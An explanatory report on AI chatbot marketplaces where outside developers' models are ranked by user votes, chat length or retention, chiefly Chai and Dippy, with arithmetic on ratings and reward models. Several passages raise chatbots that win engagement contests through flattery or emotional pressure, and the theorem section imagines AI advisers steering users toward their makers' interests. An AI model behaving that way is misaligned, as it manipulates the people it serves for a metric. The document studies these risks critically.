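# Marketplaces where outside developers' AI models compete on user metrics

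## What these marketplaces are and how they rank models

Some technology companies let outside developers offer AI models or chatbots to the public. The companies rank or pay those developers based on which of two replies users prefer, how long they chat, or whether they come back. The clearest example is Chai, a company in Palo Alto, California, whose phone app offers conversation with AI characters and companions. The app had about 1.4 million daily users in early 2025. In July 2026, while the app was going through Apple's App Store review, Chai reported annualized revenue of $100 million (Chai, 2026). Custom-chatbot stores, public leaderboards and repositories of downloadable models share some of these features.

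Chai calls its contest for developers Chaiverse. An entrant starts with a base model, a general-purpose language model that a larger organisation has trained and released for anyone to download. The entrant then fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller body of chosen text, such as a collection of role-play dialogues. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers its output depends on, so that it writes more like the new examples. The model's manner changes, but it keeps its grammar and most of its general knowledge. In a January 2024 white paper, Chai (2024) described its entrants' models as small, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and fine-tuned on whatever data the developers liked.

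The entrant uploads the result to Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, and submits it with a short piece of software. According to Chai's instructions for entrants, the company then runs the model on its own machines, and users who enter the app's "arena mode" rate it in numbers and in words. In a January 2025 Latent Space interview, *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*, Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, said that users see replies from different models and pick the better one, and that after about 5,000 replies Chai has a score it trusts. He said a newcomer's first model almost always does badly, scoring perhaps 1,000 or 1,100. The developer then tries one idea after another, often with no improvement, until something works and the score jumps. Beauchamp thinks the score alone is enough to guide developers, because they can keep whatever raises it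 and drop the rest.

In these marketplaces, outside developers supply the models or chatbots, real users supply the scores, and the scores determine who gets exposure or money. This definition excludes a company that tests two versions of its own chatbot on its customers, since no outside developers are involved. It also excludes conventional benchmarks, where a program marks a model's answers to fixed questions, because they have no users, even if they accept outside models.

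### Five designs compared

Chai's contest has all three features. It accepts fine-tuned models and also blends, in which several models share a conversation and one is picked at random to write each reply. Developers who place high on the leaderboard win cash from prizes that Chai has advertised as totaling $1 million, though Chai reports that feedback and recognition have drawn more submissions than money has.

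Dippy, a rival companion app, ran a contest that looks much the same to developers. The contest ran on Bittensor, a network that pays participants in cryptocurrency tokens. The owner of a Bittensor contest sets the criteria, "miners" compete to meet them, and "validators" rank and reward the miners' work, according to a Macrocosmos white paper on another of the network's contests. Dippy's miners submitted role-play models, which the validators scored with automatic tests. An early version of the rules, in Impel Intelligence's *Dippy SN11*, favoured small, fast models whose replies resembled those in a reference dataset and matched the length of the message they were answering. Under later rules, Dippy compared each entrant's score with every other entrant's and set rewards by the resulting win rate, with no voting by users. Dippy planned to add data from its app later. The contest's part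 of the network has since been turning to image, voice and video generation, according to TAO Daily's *Hash Rate Pod Features Bittensor's Subnet 11, Dippy AI, on Episode 147*.

OpenAI opened its GPT Store in January 2024, two months after it began letting subscribers build "GPTs", versions of ChatGPT that follow a builder's own instructions. Builders did not need to program and did not change the underlying model. OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* announced a leaderboard of popular and trending GPTs and promised to pay builders in the United States based on how much people used their GPTs, but did not explain how use would be measured. VentureBeat asked whether a visit of a few seconds would count and whether a daily user would count for more than a new one, and OpenAI replied that it would have more information soon. Analytics India Magazine later reported that the payments were starting.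 OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* says the company is now retiring custom GPTs on all ChatGPT plans and encouraging builders to move to plugins. Digital Matters' *Custom GPT Retirement on December 11* (2026) gives the date in its title, though OpenAI warns that arrangements may vary by plan.

Arena, which began in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors compare models and vote. Both the largest AI laboratories and small teams enter models. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the leaderboard lists only models that are generally available to the public. Arena offers no prize money, but a high rank is valuable publicity. When it was called LMArena, the site told visitors that their preferences had already affected how laboratories train models and which ones they release.

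Model repositories fit this category least well. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, and visitors can sort the catalogue by number of downloads, which makes popular models easier to find. But most of the people who download models are developers, and some downloads come from automated programs. A download also happens before any conversation with the model, so it doesn't measure how well the conversation went. Repositories matter here mostly because they supply models to the other kinds of marketplace. One contestant's page on Hugging Face lists 108 models, the newest named for Dippy's contest.

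| Design | What the outside developer controls | What produces the score | What a high score wins | Are all three features present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai's contest | A fine-tuned model or a blend of models | Users' votes and ratings inside the app | Leaderboard place, cash prizes | Yes |
| Dippy's contest | A fine-tuned or merged model | Automatic tests | Tokens | No: users do not supply the score |
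| OpenAI's GPT Store | Instructions for OpenAI's own model | Popularity and engagement | Leaderboard place; pay for US builders | Yes, though the outsider supplies only a chatbot |
| Arena | A complete model, already public | Votes between two anonymous models | Rank and publicity | Yes, with publicity in place of money |
| Model repositories | A complete model and its description | Downloads | A higher place in sorted lists | In part: downloads record interest, not experience |

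### From votes to a ranking

A pairwise vote is a user's choice between two models' replies to the same message. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original Arena, where a visitor typed a message, read the two replies side by side and voted. The site revealed the models' names only afterwards, and the ranking excluded votes cast once the names were visible. Hiding the names keeps users from voting for a model because its brand is famous.

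Turning thousands of such votes into one ranking takes some arithmetic, because no user compares every model with every other. Zheng and colleagues borrowed the Elo rating from chess. Each model has a rating, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. If model A has rating Ra and model B has rating Rb, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

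Suppose model A is rated 1,100 and model B is rated 1,000. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. One divided by 1.56 is about 0.64, so A should win about 64% of the votes between them. Equal ratings give 50%, a 200-point lead gives 76%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. After its first week, Chatbot Arena had about 4,700 votes. Its top model, Vicuna-13B, was rated 1,169 and the lowest of nine, StableLM, was rated 858, so Vicuna should win 86% of their matchups.

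The simplest way to calculate ratings from votes is to change a model's rating after each vote by K × (actual result − expected score), where a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and K is a constant that the platform picks. With K at 32, the favourite in the example gains about 12 points for a win and loses about 20 for a loss. If it wins 64% of the time, those gains and losses cancel out. If it wins more often, its rating rises until its expected score matches its actual win rate. Arena now uses a related method, the Bradley–Terry model, according to Arena's *FAQ*. This method finds the set of ratings that makes the full record of votes most probable, so the order of the votes no longer matters.

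Only the differences between scores within a marketplace are meaningful, so a score of 1,100 on Chai can't be compared with a score of 1,100 on Arena. The scale is also purely relative. If every model became slightly more truthful, or slightly more flattering, and this made users like them all more by the same amount, no rating would change.

Sampling error would leave a model's rating uncertain by only about ten points either way if each of Chai's 5,000 replies produced one independent vote against an opponent of known and similar strength. It is harder to know what users are responding to when they vote.

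### Other user metrics

Users give a star rating to a single reply without comparing it with another. These ratings are easy to collect, but two users who like a reply equally may rate it differently. Other metrics are based on what users do rather than on opinions they give. Chai records whether a user "retries" a message by asking the model for a different reply, which usually signals disappointment. It also records conversation length, which is how long the exchange continues after a given message. A long conversation may mean that the user is enjoying it or that they have not yet got what they came for.

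Retention is the share of new users who are still active a set number of days later. If 1,000 people install an app on 1 March and 150 of them are using it on 31 March, its day-30 retention is 15%. Companies usually measure retention with an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to two or more versions of a product and compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the versions. In the Latent Space interview, Beauchamp gives the example of spoken replies, which Chai spent three months building. The A/B test showed no change in any of Chai's metrics. The team spent a week looking for a bug, found that few users had wanted the feature, and eventually removed it.

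The drawback of day-30 retention is that it takes 30 days to measure. Beauchamp said that users' ratings of replies had cut the time Chai needed to evaluate a new model from 30 days to about three hours. That speed makes an open contest practical when there are dozens of models to judge every day. But a vote records which reply a user preferred at that moment, while retention measures whether they returned a month later.

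### Reward models and proxies

Platforms also use past user behaviour to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how well users will receive a given reply. Anthropic's paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a common use, in which the chatbot writes several replies to the same message, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Chai does this too, which is why its messages appear all at once instead of word by word. Developers can enter reward models as well as chatbots in Chai's contest.

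The result then depends on what the reward model learns to predict. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Chai's researchers compared three targets: that the conversation would continue, that the user would not retry the message, and that both would happen. They ran a 30-day A/B test of the three against a version with no reward model, and tracked conversation length, retries and retention. The share of users who stayed fell roughly exponentially, but more slowly with a reward model. In an earlier experiment, they had found that training on retries lengthened conversations much less than training on whether the conversation continued. A platform's choice of user metric therefore partly determines which kind of chatbot wins.

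All these numbers are proxies for something harder to measure. In its white paper, Chai names engagement, which it calculates from screen time, as its main goal, but says screen time is a noisy guide to any one model because changes elsewhere in the app also affect it. Chai therefore uses retries, star ratings and conversation length as proxies for screen time, and has considered combining them in a weighted sum. However carefully Chai measures these, they can't show whether screen time reflects anything good in the user's life.

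Most of the disagreement about these marketplaces starts with the use of votes and chat time to rank models. Defenders hold that people are good judges of their own conversations, and better ones than a small team of engineers guessing on their behalf. Critics reply that a contest keeps and promotes whatever scores best, regardless of why, and that flattery or emotional pressure may score very well. How well these metrics track what is good for users is partly an empirical question, and so is what behaviour they favour when many developers compete on them. If the scores do mislead, a platform could change the metric or require models to pass a safety check before entry, but it is unclear how much either would help. Another question is who is responsible when a chatbot harms someone, since one company trained the base model, an outside developer fine-tuned it, and the platform wrote the rule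 that ranked it first.

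## How submissions are tested, ranked and paid on Chai and Dippy

Chai opened its platform to outside developers on 4 April 2023 and called the first version of its contest Guanaco. In Chai Research's *Chai Prize*, one of the company's engineers described the team's goals for the contest. Anyone who knew Python should be able to enter a model without help from Chai's staff, and the first user feedback should arrive within about five minutes. Users who switched to a contestant's model should notice no extra delay. The system should need at most three engineers to run, because the company had fewer than ten people.

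### From upload to first rating

The developer submits a model with a single command, which tells Chai's servers where to find it on Hugging Face. The servers download the model, run basic checks, convert it to a format that loads quickly and copy it to storage near the machines that will run it. In 2023 this took two or three minutes. Starting the model on Chai's rented cluster of about 700 graphics processors then took less than two minutes more.

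Chai tested whether the model replied fast enough before showing it to any users. The engineer mentioned only technical checks, though Chai has also used a safety filter at times. Speed affects the fairness of the contest because a good model on slow hardware could score like a less engaging one. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Chai's researchers added artificial delays to replies and found that one extra second shortened conversations by about 3%, and two seconds by about 6%.

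In the contest's early months, a user had to choose an experimental mode and agree to share the conversation. The app then picked a model that needed feedback, usually one of the newest. After a certain number of messages, or when the user left the chat, the app prompted the user for a thumbs-up rating and a written comment. The developer could download the ratings and comments along with the anonymised conversation, which could help explain why a model did badly.

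Chai later adopted pairwise votes like Chatbot Arena's, but the voters were still users who had chosen an experimental mode and consented to share their chats. The ranking reflects their tastes, which may differ from those of the far larger number of users who never open that mode.

### What 5,000 votes can settle

A margin of about ten Elo points for a model tested on 5,000 replies is the best case, since it assumes 5,000 independent votes against opponents of known strength. If the model wins about half of those votes, the uncertainty in its win rate is

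standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0071

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, about 1.4 percentage points either way. When two models are nearly evenly matched, each Elo point changes the expected win rate by (ln 10 / 400) × 0.25, or about 0.14 percentage points. Dividing 1.4 by 0.14 gives the margin of ten Elo points.

That is precise enough to sort good models from bad ones, but less useful at the top of a leaderboard, where small gaps decide who wins. When two entrants each have 5,000 votes, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 14 points, so a lead of 10 could easily be luck. Halving the margin would take four times as many votes.

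The real margin is probably wider. In the Latent Space interview, Beauchamp spoke of 5,000 replies at one point and 5,000 users at another, but neither figure is a count of votes. If users voted on only one reply in ten, the margin would grow to about 30 points. Several votes from one person also carry less information than the same number from different people.

Testing many models at once also tends to inflate the top score. If Chai tested 50 equally good models with 5,000 votes each, chance alone would put the highest scorer about 11 points above its true rating, on average. A developer who submits dozens of slight variations and keeps the best one is partly selecting for luck, so that model's score will tend to fall if Chai tests it again.

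Even so, testing became much faster. Beauchamp said that the team once got through about three models a week and at one stage struggled to manage even five a month. By early 2025 Chai was evaluating 20 to 50 a day, or 140 to 350 a week. Chai also uses the system it built for outsiders to test its own models, and Beauchamp said that its team, with about five AI researchers, was getting through at least 100 a week. A large share of the entries may therefore have come from inside the company.

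The older method, a 30-day retention test, could not have run at that pace. Chai's researchers used at least 10,000 new users in each group. If 15% of users stay for 30 days, comparing two groups of that size measures the difference in retention to within about one percentage point. But testing 50 models a day would take 500,000 new users daily, when the app had about 1.4 million daily users in total. By contrast, rating 50 models on 5,000 replies each takes 250,000 replies. Beauchamp said a typical session lasts 90 minutes and has perhaps 150 messages, so about 1,700 sessions would supply enough replies.

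The fast score is a good substitute for the slow test only if both pick the same winners. Chai hasn't published a comparison of its Elo ratings with retention. It has published one for chat length, in which the two measures disagreed.

### Training a filter on chat length, retries and stars

That comparison comes from Chai's 2023 work on reward models. Training a reward model normally requires people to read and label thousands of replies. Chai instead tried three kinds of label based on what users had already done in 50 million partial conversations from the app.

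The first came from chat length. The researchers assumed that the last few replies before a user left had failed to hold the user's interest and that the earlier ones had succeeded. In a conversation with ten replies, they might label the first eight "engaging" and the last two "not engaging". They tried labeling the last one, two, four or eight replies "not engaging", and two worked best. The method is crude, since people also leave for reasons unrelated to the chat, but some of that noise averages out over millions of conversations.

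The second kind of label came from retries. If the user asked for a different reply, the original counted as a failure, and every other reply counted as a success. The third came from star ratings, which the app requested for about 5% of replies on a scale of one to four. These contained little information because 84% were four stars. A reward model that learned to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only about 1%, which is within the margin of error. One that learned to avoid the lowest ratings lengthened conversations by 9 or 10%.

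The researchers then used the reward model to pick the best of N candidate replies, a method called best-of-N selection, without changing the chatbot itself. Compared with four candidates, eight lengthened conversations by 7% and 16 by about 14%, but each doubling of N also doubles the computation needed to generate replies. The researchers settled on four. By early 2025, according to Beauchamp, Chai was generating 16.

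Adding training data helped more than enlarging the reward model. Each tenfold increase in the number of training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold increase in the reward model's size added about 5. Chai's logs may therefore give it an advantage over a competitor with better engineers but fewer users.

The researchers first randomly assigned new and existing users to a version of the app with or without the reward model, and measured average conversation length over at least 12 hours. If a reward model beat the previous best, they then ran the 30-day retention test on new users. The chatbot was GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. Chai had fine-tuned it on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland.

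Chai's headline results were conversations up to 70% longer and retention more than 30% higher. The abstract presents the longer conversations as the cause of the higher retention. But the version that raised retention by 30% made conversations only 17% longer, as the 30-day test of three reward models showed:

| What the reward model learned to predict | Change in chat length | Change in retries | Change in day-30 retention |
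|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation will continue | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user will not retry the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, so a contest that ranked these three versions by chat length would have put the worst one for retention first. The stated margins on retention are about plus or minus 4.5 percentage points, so the gap between 12% and 25% is probably not due to chance. This is a single 2023 experiment on a model that is now very old, and the paper has placeholders such as "X%" in place of some results. It still shows that two measures of engagement, taken from the same users in the same month, can rank models differently.

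All the changes are relative, too. If 15% of users normally stayed for 30 days, a 30% improvement would mean that 19.5% did.

### Blending several models into one chatbot

Chai's next idea was to combine models with different strengths. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that gives each model an equal chance of writing the next reply. The chosen model first reads the whole conversation so far, including the other models' replies.

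At each turn, the chance of getting a particular reply is the average of the chances under the separate models:

P(reply | conversation) = (1/N) × [P₁(reply | conversation) + … + P_N(reply | conversation)]

If three models would answer a certain message with a joke 60%, 30% and 0% of the time, the blend will joke 30% of the time. The models also influence each other, because language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given. Once the funny model has made a joke, that joke is part of the conversation given to the serious model, which may pick up some of the tone. Only one model has to run for each reply, which keeps the amount of computation low.

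Lu and colleagues blended three small models: Pygmalion (6 billion parameters), a model of Chai's own (6 billion) and Vicuna (13 billion). They gave each small model, the blend, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 to separate groups of Chai users, then measured retention and engagement (the average time a user spent on the app) over 30 days. Each small model had lower engagement than GPT-3.5, but the blend had higher engagement than GPT-3.5 while using about one-twentieth of the computing per reply.

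The comparison with GPT-3.5 was not quite equal, because Chai had fine-tuned the small models on conversations and given them the reward-model filter, while Lu and colleagues mention neither step for GPT-3.5. The filter alone can't explain the blend's win over GPT-3.5, since the small models also had it and lost to GPT-3.5 individually. The most convincing result is therefore the blend's win over its own component models.

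The paper reports its results carelessly in places. It gives the size of each group as 5,000 users in a figure caption but as at least 10,000 in the text, and it dates the same results to day 30 in one place and day 20 in another. The table of summary results has no margins of error. The general finding may well be right, but readers can't tell from the paper how certain it is.

Vicuna lost many users at the start, but those who stayed left more slowly than the blend's users did. Lu and colleagues estimated that Vicuna would need about a year to catch up with the blend on retention, which is a long extrapolation from 30 days of data. Still, a model that loses many users early but keeps the rest for longer would do badly in a test that ends after three hours, and its developer would have good reason to abandon it.

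### What happens to the winners

Most submissions are scored but not used. Beauchamp said that Chai can disregard the bottom 80%. The models in the top 20% differ in character. For example, one may be very descriptive, while another may have a strong personality. Chai can blend these models or use them to build the chatbot that everyone sees.

In *Introducing*, Chai Research announced Chaiverse v0.0.1, the first default model to come from its contest. The model went to all of the app's users, so a contest entry can shape the replies that users receive even if they never joined the experimental mode or voted. Chai had shown users more than 7,000 models over 12 months and chosen among them for intelligence, creativity and "alignment" (respecting what the user wants). It reported that the new model improved on its predecessor by 32%, 47% and 55% on these criteria, but did not explain how it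 measured them.

In its January 2024 white paper, Chai proposed a "controller" that would read each conversation and choose the most suitable of the models Chai was collecting, much as a video site chooses what to recommend. The controller would represent the model and the conversation each as a short list of numbers, then multiply the two lists entry by entry to get a score.

The company's example uses three qualities: role-play, creativity and information. A certain model has the values 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, so it is strong on creativity and weak on role-play. The conversation has the values 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7, which means that it calls mostly for information. The score is

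(0.1 × 0.4) + (0.8 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.04 + 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.49

This is a dot product, which is large when the model is strong in the qualities the conversation needs. A second model with the values 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9 would score 0.12 + 0.06 + 0.63 = 0.81 on the same conversation, so the controller would choose it, even though the first model is far more creative.

Getting the numbers is the hard part. A language model can turn the conversation into a list of values, and Chai considered two ways to get values for the contestants' models. It could learn them from user behaviour, as YouTube does for videos, but then nobody would know what the values meant, and Chai would have to retrain the controller often because the contest gets dozens of new entries a day. Or it could have a strong model such as GPT-4 grade each entry on a fixed list of qualities. New entries would then be easy to add,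 but Chai would have to decide in advance which qualities mattered.

It isn't clear how well the idea worked. Chai Research announced at the launch of Chaiverse v0.0.1 that a new controller had raised engagement by more than 20%, but didn't describe the test. About a year after the white paper, Beauchamp told Latent Space that predicting which model a user would enjoy most was expensive and "not a huge source of like edge or improvement". He preferred random blending, which gave most of the benefit for almost no effort.

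The white paper also contains Chai's boldest claim for crowdsourcing, a 68% gain in engagement over GPT-3.5. This figure combines two results. Over four months, Chai's in-house models reached day-30 engagement 20% higher than GPT-3.5's. A combination of the contest's best models then beat the in-house models by 40%, and 1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68. Only the second result measures outside developers' contribution. Multiplying the two also assumes that the in-house models still had their 20% lead during the second comparison, and Chai published no group sizes or margins of error for either comparison.

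These results are out of date as evidence about today's models, since GPT-3.5 is several generations old. They do support the narrower conclusion that outside developers competing on a score could use small models to improve the metric Chai cared about. None of the experiments measured whether users were better off. A user who came back every day because they had stopped seeing friends would have counted as retained, just like one who came back because the chats were fun.

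### The prize money

By early 2025, according to Beauchamp, Chai had paid model creators over $100,000, compared with the $1 million it advertises. He said the payments had little effect on how often people submitted models, but changed what they could afford to build. With some prize money, a developer could rent eight high-end processors overnight and fine-tune a model with 70 billion parameters. One entrant, who was about 17, spent all of the $1,000 Chai gave him on a computer and sent a photograph of it.

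This is a founder's untested impression of developers who had already joined. It doesn't cover people who signed up because of a $1 million prize, or who might have signed up if the payments had been larger. But if he is right, the prize is a minor part of the incentive, and the choice of metric matters more than the size of the prize, because people who enjoy making a number go up will work on whatever raises it, paid or not.

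### Dippy's contest

In the first version of its contest rules, from 2024, Dippy asked for models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, about the size of Chai's early entries. Miners could train a model from scratch, fine-tune an existing one or merge several. They uploaded the result to Hugging Face and registered it with a command tied to their cryptocurrency wallet.

Validators then ran the automatic tests of size, speed, reply length and similarity to reference replies. Dippy called the length test "vibe matching", presumably because people who write short messages tend to want short replies.

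A model could do well on all of this and still be a poor companion. Any line of role-play has many good replies, but a similarity test gives credit only to those close to the reference. The datasets were also public, so miners could train on the same text that validators would use for marking. The tests involved no users, though, so a model gained nothing by making people feel guilty about leaving.

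Dippy didn't explain why it began with automatic scores, but one reason may have been that nobody would be chatting with the entries in the first phase. Its roadmap left the public chat site, which would run the best model of the week, until the second phase. Automatic tests also suit Bittensor, which pays out tokens continuously and relies on validators to agree about who has earned them. Validators can agree more easily when they all run the same test than when they have to trust a company's report of what its users liked.

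Although many parties took part in the ranking, Dippy ran the test that produced the scores. The validators' software sent each model to a scoring service that Dippy hosted. Validators could in principle run their own copy, but Dippy advised against this in June 2024 because of technical problems and later disabled the option.

The later rules converted scores into win rates and based rewards on them. If three models scored 0.90, 0.89 and 0.50, the first would beat both of the others, the second would beat one and the third would beat none. The first model's win rate would be 100% and the second's 50%, despite a gap of only 0.01 in their scores. This gives miners a strong incentive to find any small advantage. It also encourages cheating, because every entry is on Hugging Face, where rivals can download it. A miner could copy the leading model and change it slightly in the hope of edging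 ahead. Dippy responded by adjusting scores according to when each miner had submitted, to discourage copying.

Dippy planned to bring in users eventually. Its first roadmap had separate categories for funny, romantic and therapeutic models, with the best of each to go on the public site. In a later version, Dippy dropped the categories and promised to put the top model into its app, and then use the app's data to redefine what counted as a good role-play model. TAO Times' *Bittensor Pyramid Scheme* reported that the app would "soon" use the miners' models, but it is unclear whether it ever did. By the time TAO Daily covered the company, all of the app's text came through a different part of the Bittensor network, one that supplies computing power.

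### Where the two contests stand in 2026

Dippy's role-play contest appears to be over. Its leaderboard was still running in April 2025, according to Hugging Face. By January 2026, Learn Bittensor's *Dippy Studio* listed the contest's slot on the network as a media-generation service. By April the slot belonged to an unrelated project, described in TrajectoryRL's *trajrl*, that rewards miners for writing instructions for AI agents, and it was still there in June. The contest seems to have ended without testing whether models that won on automatic scores would also have done best with Dippy's users.

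It is less clear whether developers are still competing on Chai. Its submission software was still available at the end of April 2026, with the $1 million offer attached, and Chai Research still had the code public in May, but neither proves that anyone was entering models or winning money. Chai has published no recent figures for outside developers, the models they submit or the prizes it has paid, so the contest's size in late 2026 is unknown. The most detailed public account of how the contest works is still Beauchamp's, from early 2025.

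## The case that users' choices are the best judge of models

William Beauchamp thinks that users should decide what a chatbot is like, partly because his own guesses were poor. He told Latent Space that in Chai's early days he wrote new bots night after night, including one that summarised the news and one that suggested recipes, but hardly anyone used them. Then his sister, who was learning to program, wrote a therapist bot. The next day the app had 20 active users, who spent an average of 20 minutes on it. Chai later gave users simple tools for making their own characters, and they invented categories that Beauchamp says he would never have guessed, including a playground bully for people who enjoy an argument.

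Beauchamp thinks other AI companies are guessing too. He says the biggest problem for users is that AI is "generated by middle-aged men in Silicon Valley", who decide what is funny or boring for people quite unlike themselves. If users don't make those decisions, engineers will, or the workers whom AI companies pay to label examples. "The humans know what they want", he said, and the most direct way to find out is to show them two replies and ask which is better.

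He also argues that "you can't cheat consumers", because switching is easy. Someone who gets bored with Chai can try its larger rival Character.AI for a day and then come back. According to Beauchamp, most users who compared the two apps preferred Character.AI until about October 2024 and Chai after that, once Chai's faster testing had begun to improve its models. But he is a founder interpreting comments from his own users, and Character.AI's founders also left for Google that year. Easy switching does mean that a dull companion will lose its users, but it protects them less against harms they don't notice.

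Beauchamp himself raised a problem with votes. He said he could make any model 20% funnier by training it to swear, and wondered whether gains like that were superficial. His answer is to collect more feedback and make it more robust, which Chai can do because it has so many users. But more votes only reduce random error. If users reliably prefer the reply with the swear word, more votes will confirm that preference without showing whether the model has improved. A defender could argue that if people find swearing funny, then it is funny, and that a company has no business overruling them. That argument is convincing for jokes but less so for medical advice.

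### Letting anyone contribute

Beauchamp's second argument is about who gets to build the models. To make a television show, he said, you have to persuade a company like Disney to pay for it, but anyone can post a video on YouTube, and its algorithm will promote the video if people want to watch it. He thinks stars such as MrBeast and Joe Rogan would never have had their chance otherwise. He also compares Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, with the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which a central staff compiled. CHAI's *Crowdsourcing AGI* applies the idea to AI, with people around the world each training a specialist model and the platform combining the models into something better than any one of them.

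Beauchamp expects the AI industry to end up looking like finance, where specialised firms trade in a shared market. Developers already upload hundreds of language models to Hugging Face every day, and each takes somebody hours of work. A platform can test them on users to find the good ones. When an interviewer asked whether Chai should hire the teenage entrant who had spent his winnings on a computer, Beauchamp said that a platform can't hire every good creator, and that the best ones will change from year to year.

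This is a good argument for open entry, since no company can know in advance who will have the next good idea, but a weaker one for ranking by user metrics. YouTube does promote what people watch, but Wikipedia's volunteers choose between versions of an article by checking them against published sources and removing what fails, rather than by how long people spend reading them. Beauchamp himself mentions deleting text as a way of contributing. Wikipedia's success therefore shows that open contribution can work with editorial standards, but not whether it can work when contributions are ranked by popularity.

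### Fresh votes and fixed tests

Arena's founders defend votes on different grounds, pointing to two problems with conventional benchmarks. Once a benchmark's fixed questions are public, they can end up in training data, and a model may then do well because it was trained on the answers. These benchmarks also need an answer key, and many of the things people want from a chatbot, such as a poem, don't have one. In the 2024 paper *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues argued that live votes avoid both problems because visitors bring their own questions and judge the answers themselves. By January 2024 Arena had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. The researchers sorted the questions into 600 topics, and the largest accounted for only 1% of the total.

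Chiang and colleagues also had graduate students at Berkeley check some of the votes. The students compared answers from GPT-4-Turbo with answers from two weaker models, without knowing which was which, and spent three to five minutes on each pair looking up the facts. The crowd agreed with these experts 73 to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79 to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to ordinary users missing factual errors.

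These results are less impressive than they look because the models were unequal. The experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo in more than 80% of the comparisons, so a voter who always chose it, without reading anything, would have agreed with the experts about as often as the crowd did. The models are also long out of date. The researchers acknowledged that Arena's voters were probably mostly hobbyists and researchers, and that they had measured helpfulness but not safety.

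The argument that fixed tests become less useful as models improve has held up better, and Beauchamp makes it too. He said that once models pass a test, the company has to invent another, whereas asking people which of two replies they prefer is always informative. Chai used a safety test but stopped needing it within about a month because its models had improved. In an open contest, though, that is a poor reason to stop testing, since a new developer could enter a model next week that fails.

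### A theorem about misaligned providers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) also makes a mathematical argument for competition. It shows that a person who can choose among several AI providers may do about as well as if one of them shared her aims, even when none does.

One of their examples is a doctor who consults AI systems made by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover, but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. Suppose there are two companies, and each values outcomes as the doctor does, except that it adds 0.2 when she picks its drug. The average of the two companies' values is then the doctor's own value plus 0.1, whichever drug she picks, so it ranks the drugs exactly as she would.

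That average lies in the convex hull of the two companies' aims. A convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of some points, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. On a map, the convex hull of two towns is the straight line between them, and the convex hull of three towns is a triangle. Here the points are utility functions, which give a number for how good each outcome is for someone. The theorem requires that for some set of weights w and some constant c,

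−ε ≤ w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y) ≤ ε

for every action a that the user could take and every state of the world y. U₁ to U_k are the providers' utilities, u is the user's, and ε is the largest mismatch between the weighted average and what the user wants. Nobody needs to know the weights, as long as they exist.

In the version of the game closest to a marketplace, each provider first commits to a way of conversing, much as a company fixes a model's parameters before releasing it. The user then works out which provider's model would serve her best, talks to that one, and acts on what she learns. Even the providers she didn't choose care about what she does, just as a drug company profits from a prescription for its drug no matter whose AI recommended it.

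Collina and colleagues look at the game's Nash equilibria, which are situations where no provider could do better by changing its own behaviour alone. They prove that in every one of them

user's expected utility ≥ U* − 2ε

where U* is what she would get from a provider whose aims were the same as hers. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and the mismatch is 0.05, she loses at most 0.1. They prove similar results, with extra assumptions, for a user who consults all the providers at once.

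Their courtroom example shows how competition produces this result. A judge has two advisers, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, who both know whether the defendant is guilty. The judge knows only that two-thirds of defendants are. The three of them value the possible outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Prosecutor | Defence lawyer | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convict a guilty person | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Convict an innocent person | 1 | 0 | 1 |
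| Acquit a guilty person | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Acquit an innocent person | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The judge's score is always the sum of the advisers' scores, which is twice their average. Doubling every score changes nobody's preferences, so the condition holds exactly.

A judge who knew the truth would score 2 every time. If each adviser ignores the other, she averages only 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone without any advice. The prosecutor calls every defendant guilty. The defence lawyer calls all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones innocent, because she would stop acquitting on his word if he included any more of the guilty.

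Now suppose the judge relies on whichever adviser serves her better, and both advisers know this. When she learns the whole truth, the prosecutor averages 4/3 and the defence lawyer 2/3, which add up to 2. If she averages less than 2, the advisers' averages also add up to less than 2, so at least one of them must be getting less than honesty would bring. That adviser gains by telling the truth, because the judge will then rely on them, so the situation is stable only when she averages the full 2.

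### Testing the assumptions

Collina and colleagues also tested whether a mixture of models can match a user better than any single model does. In one experiment, a language model playing an ordinary person with common sense scored 1,000 ethical scenarios. The researchers then reworded its instructions to produce 100 slightly different judges. The best weighted mixture of these judges had about 52% less squared error than the best individual judge. When the target was people's average film ratings, the best mixtures had 71 to 75% less. The weights matter because a plain average did badly in both experiments.

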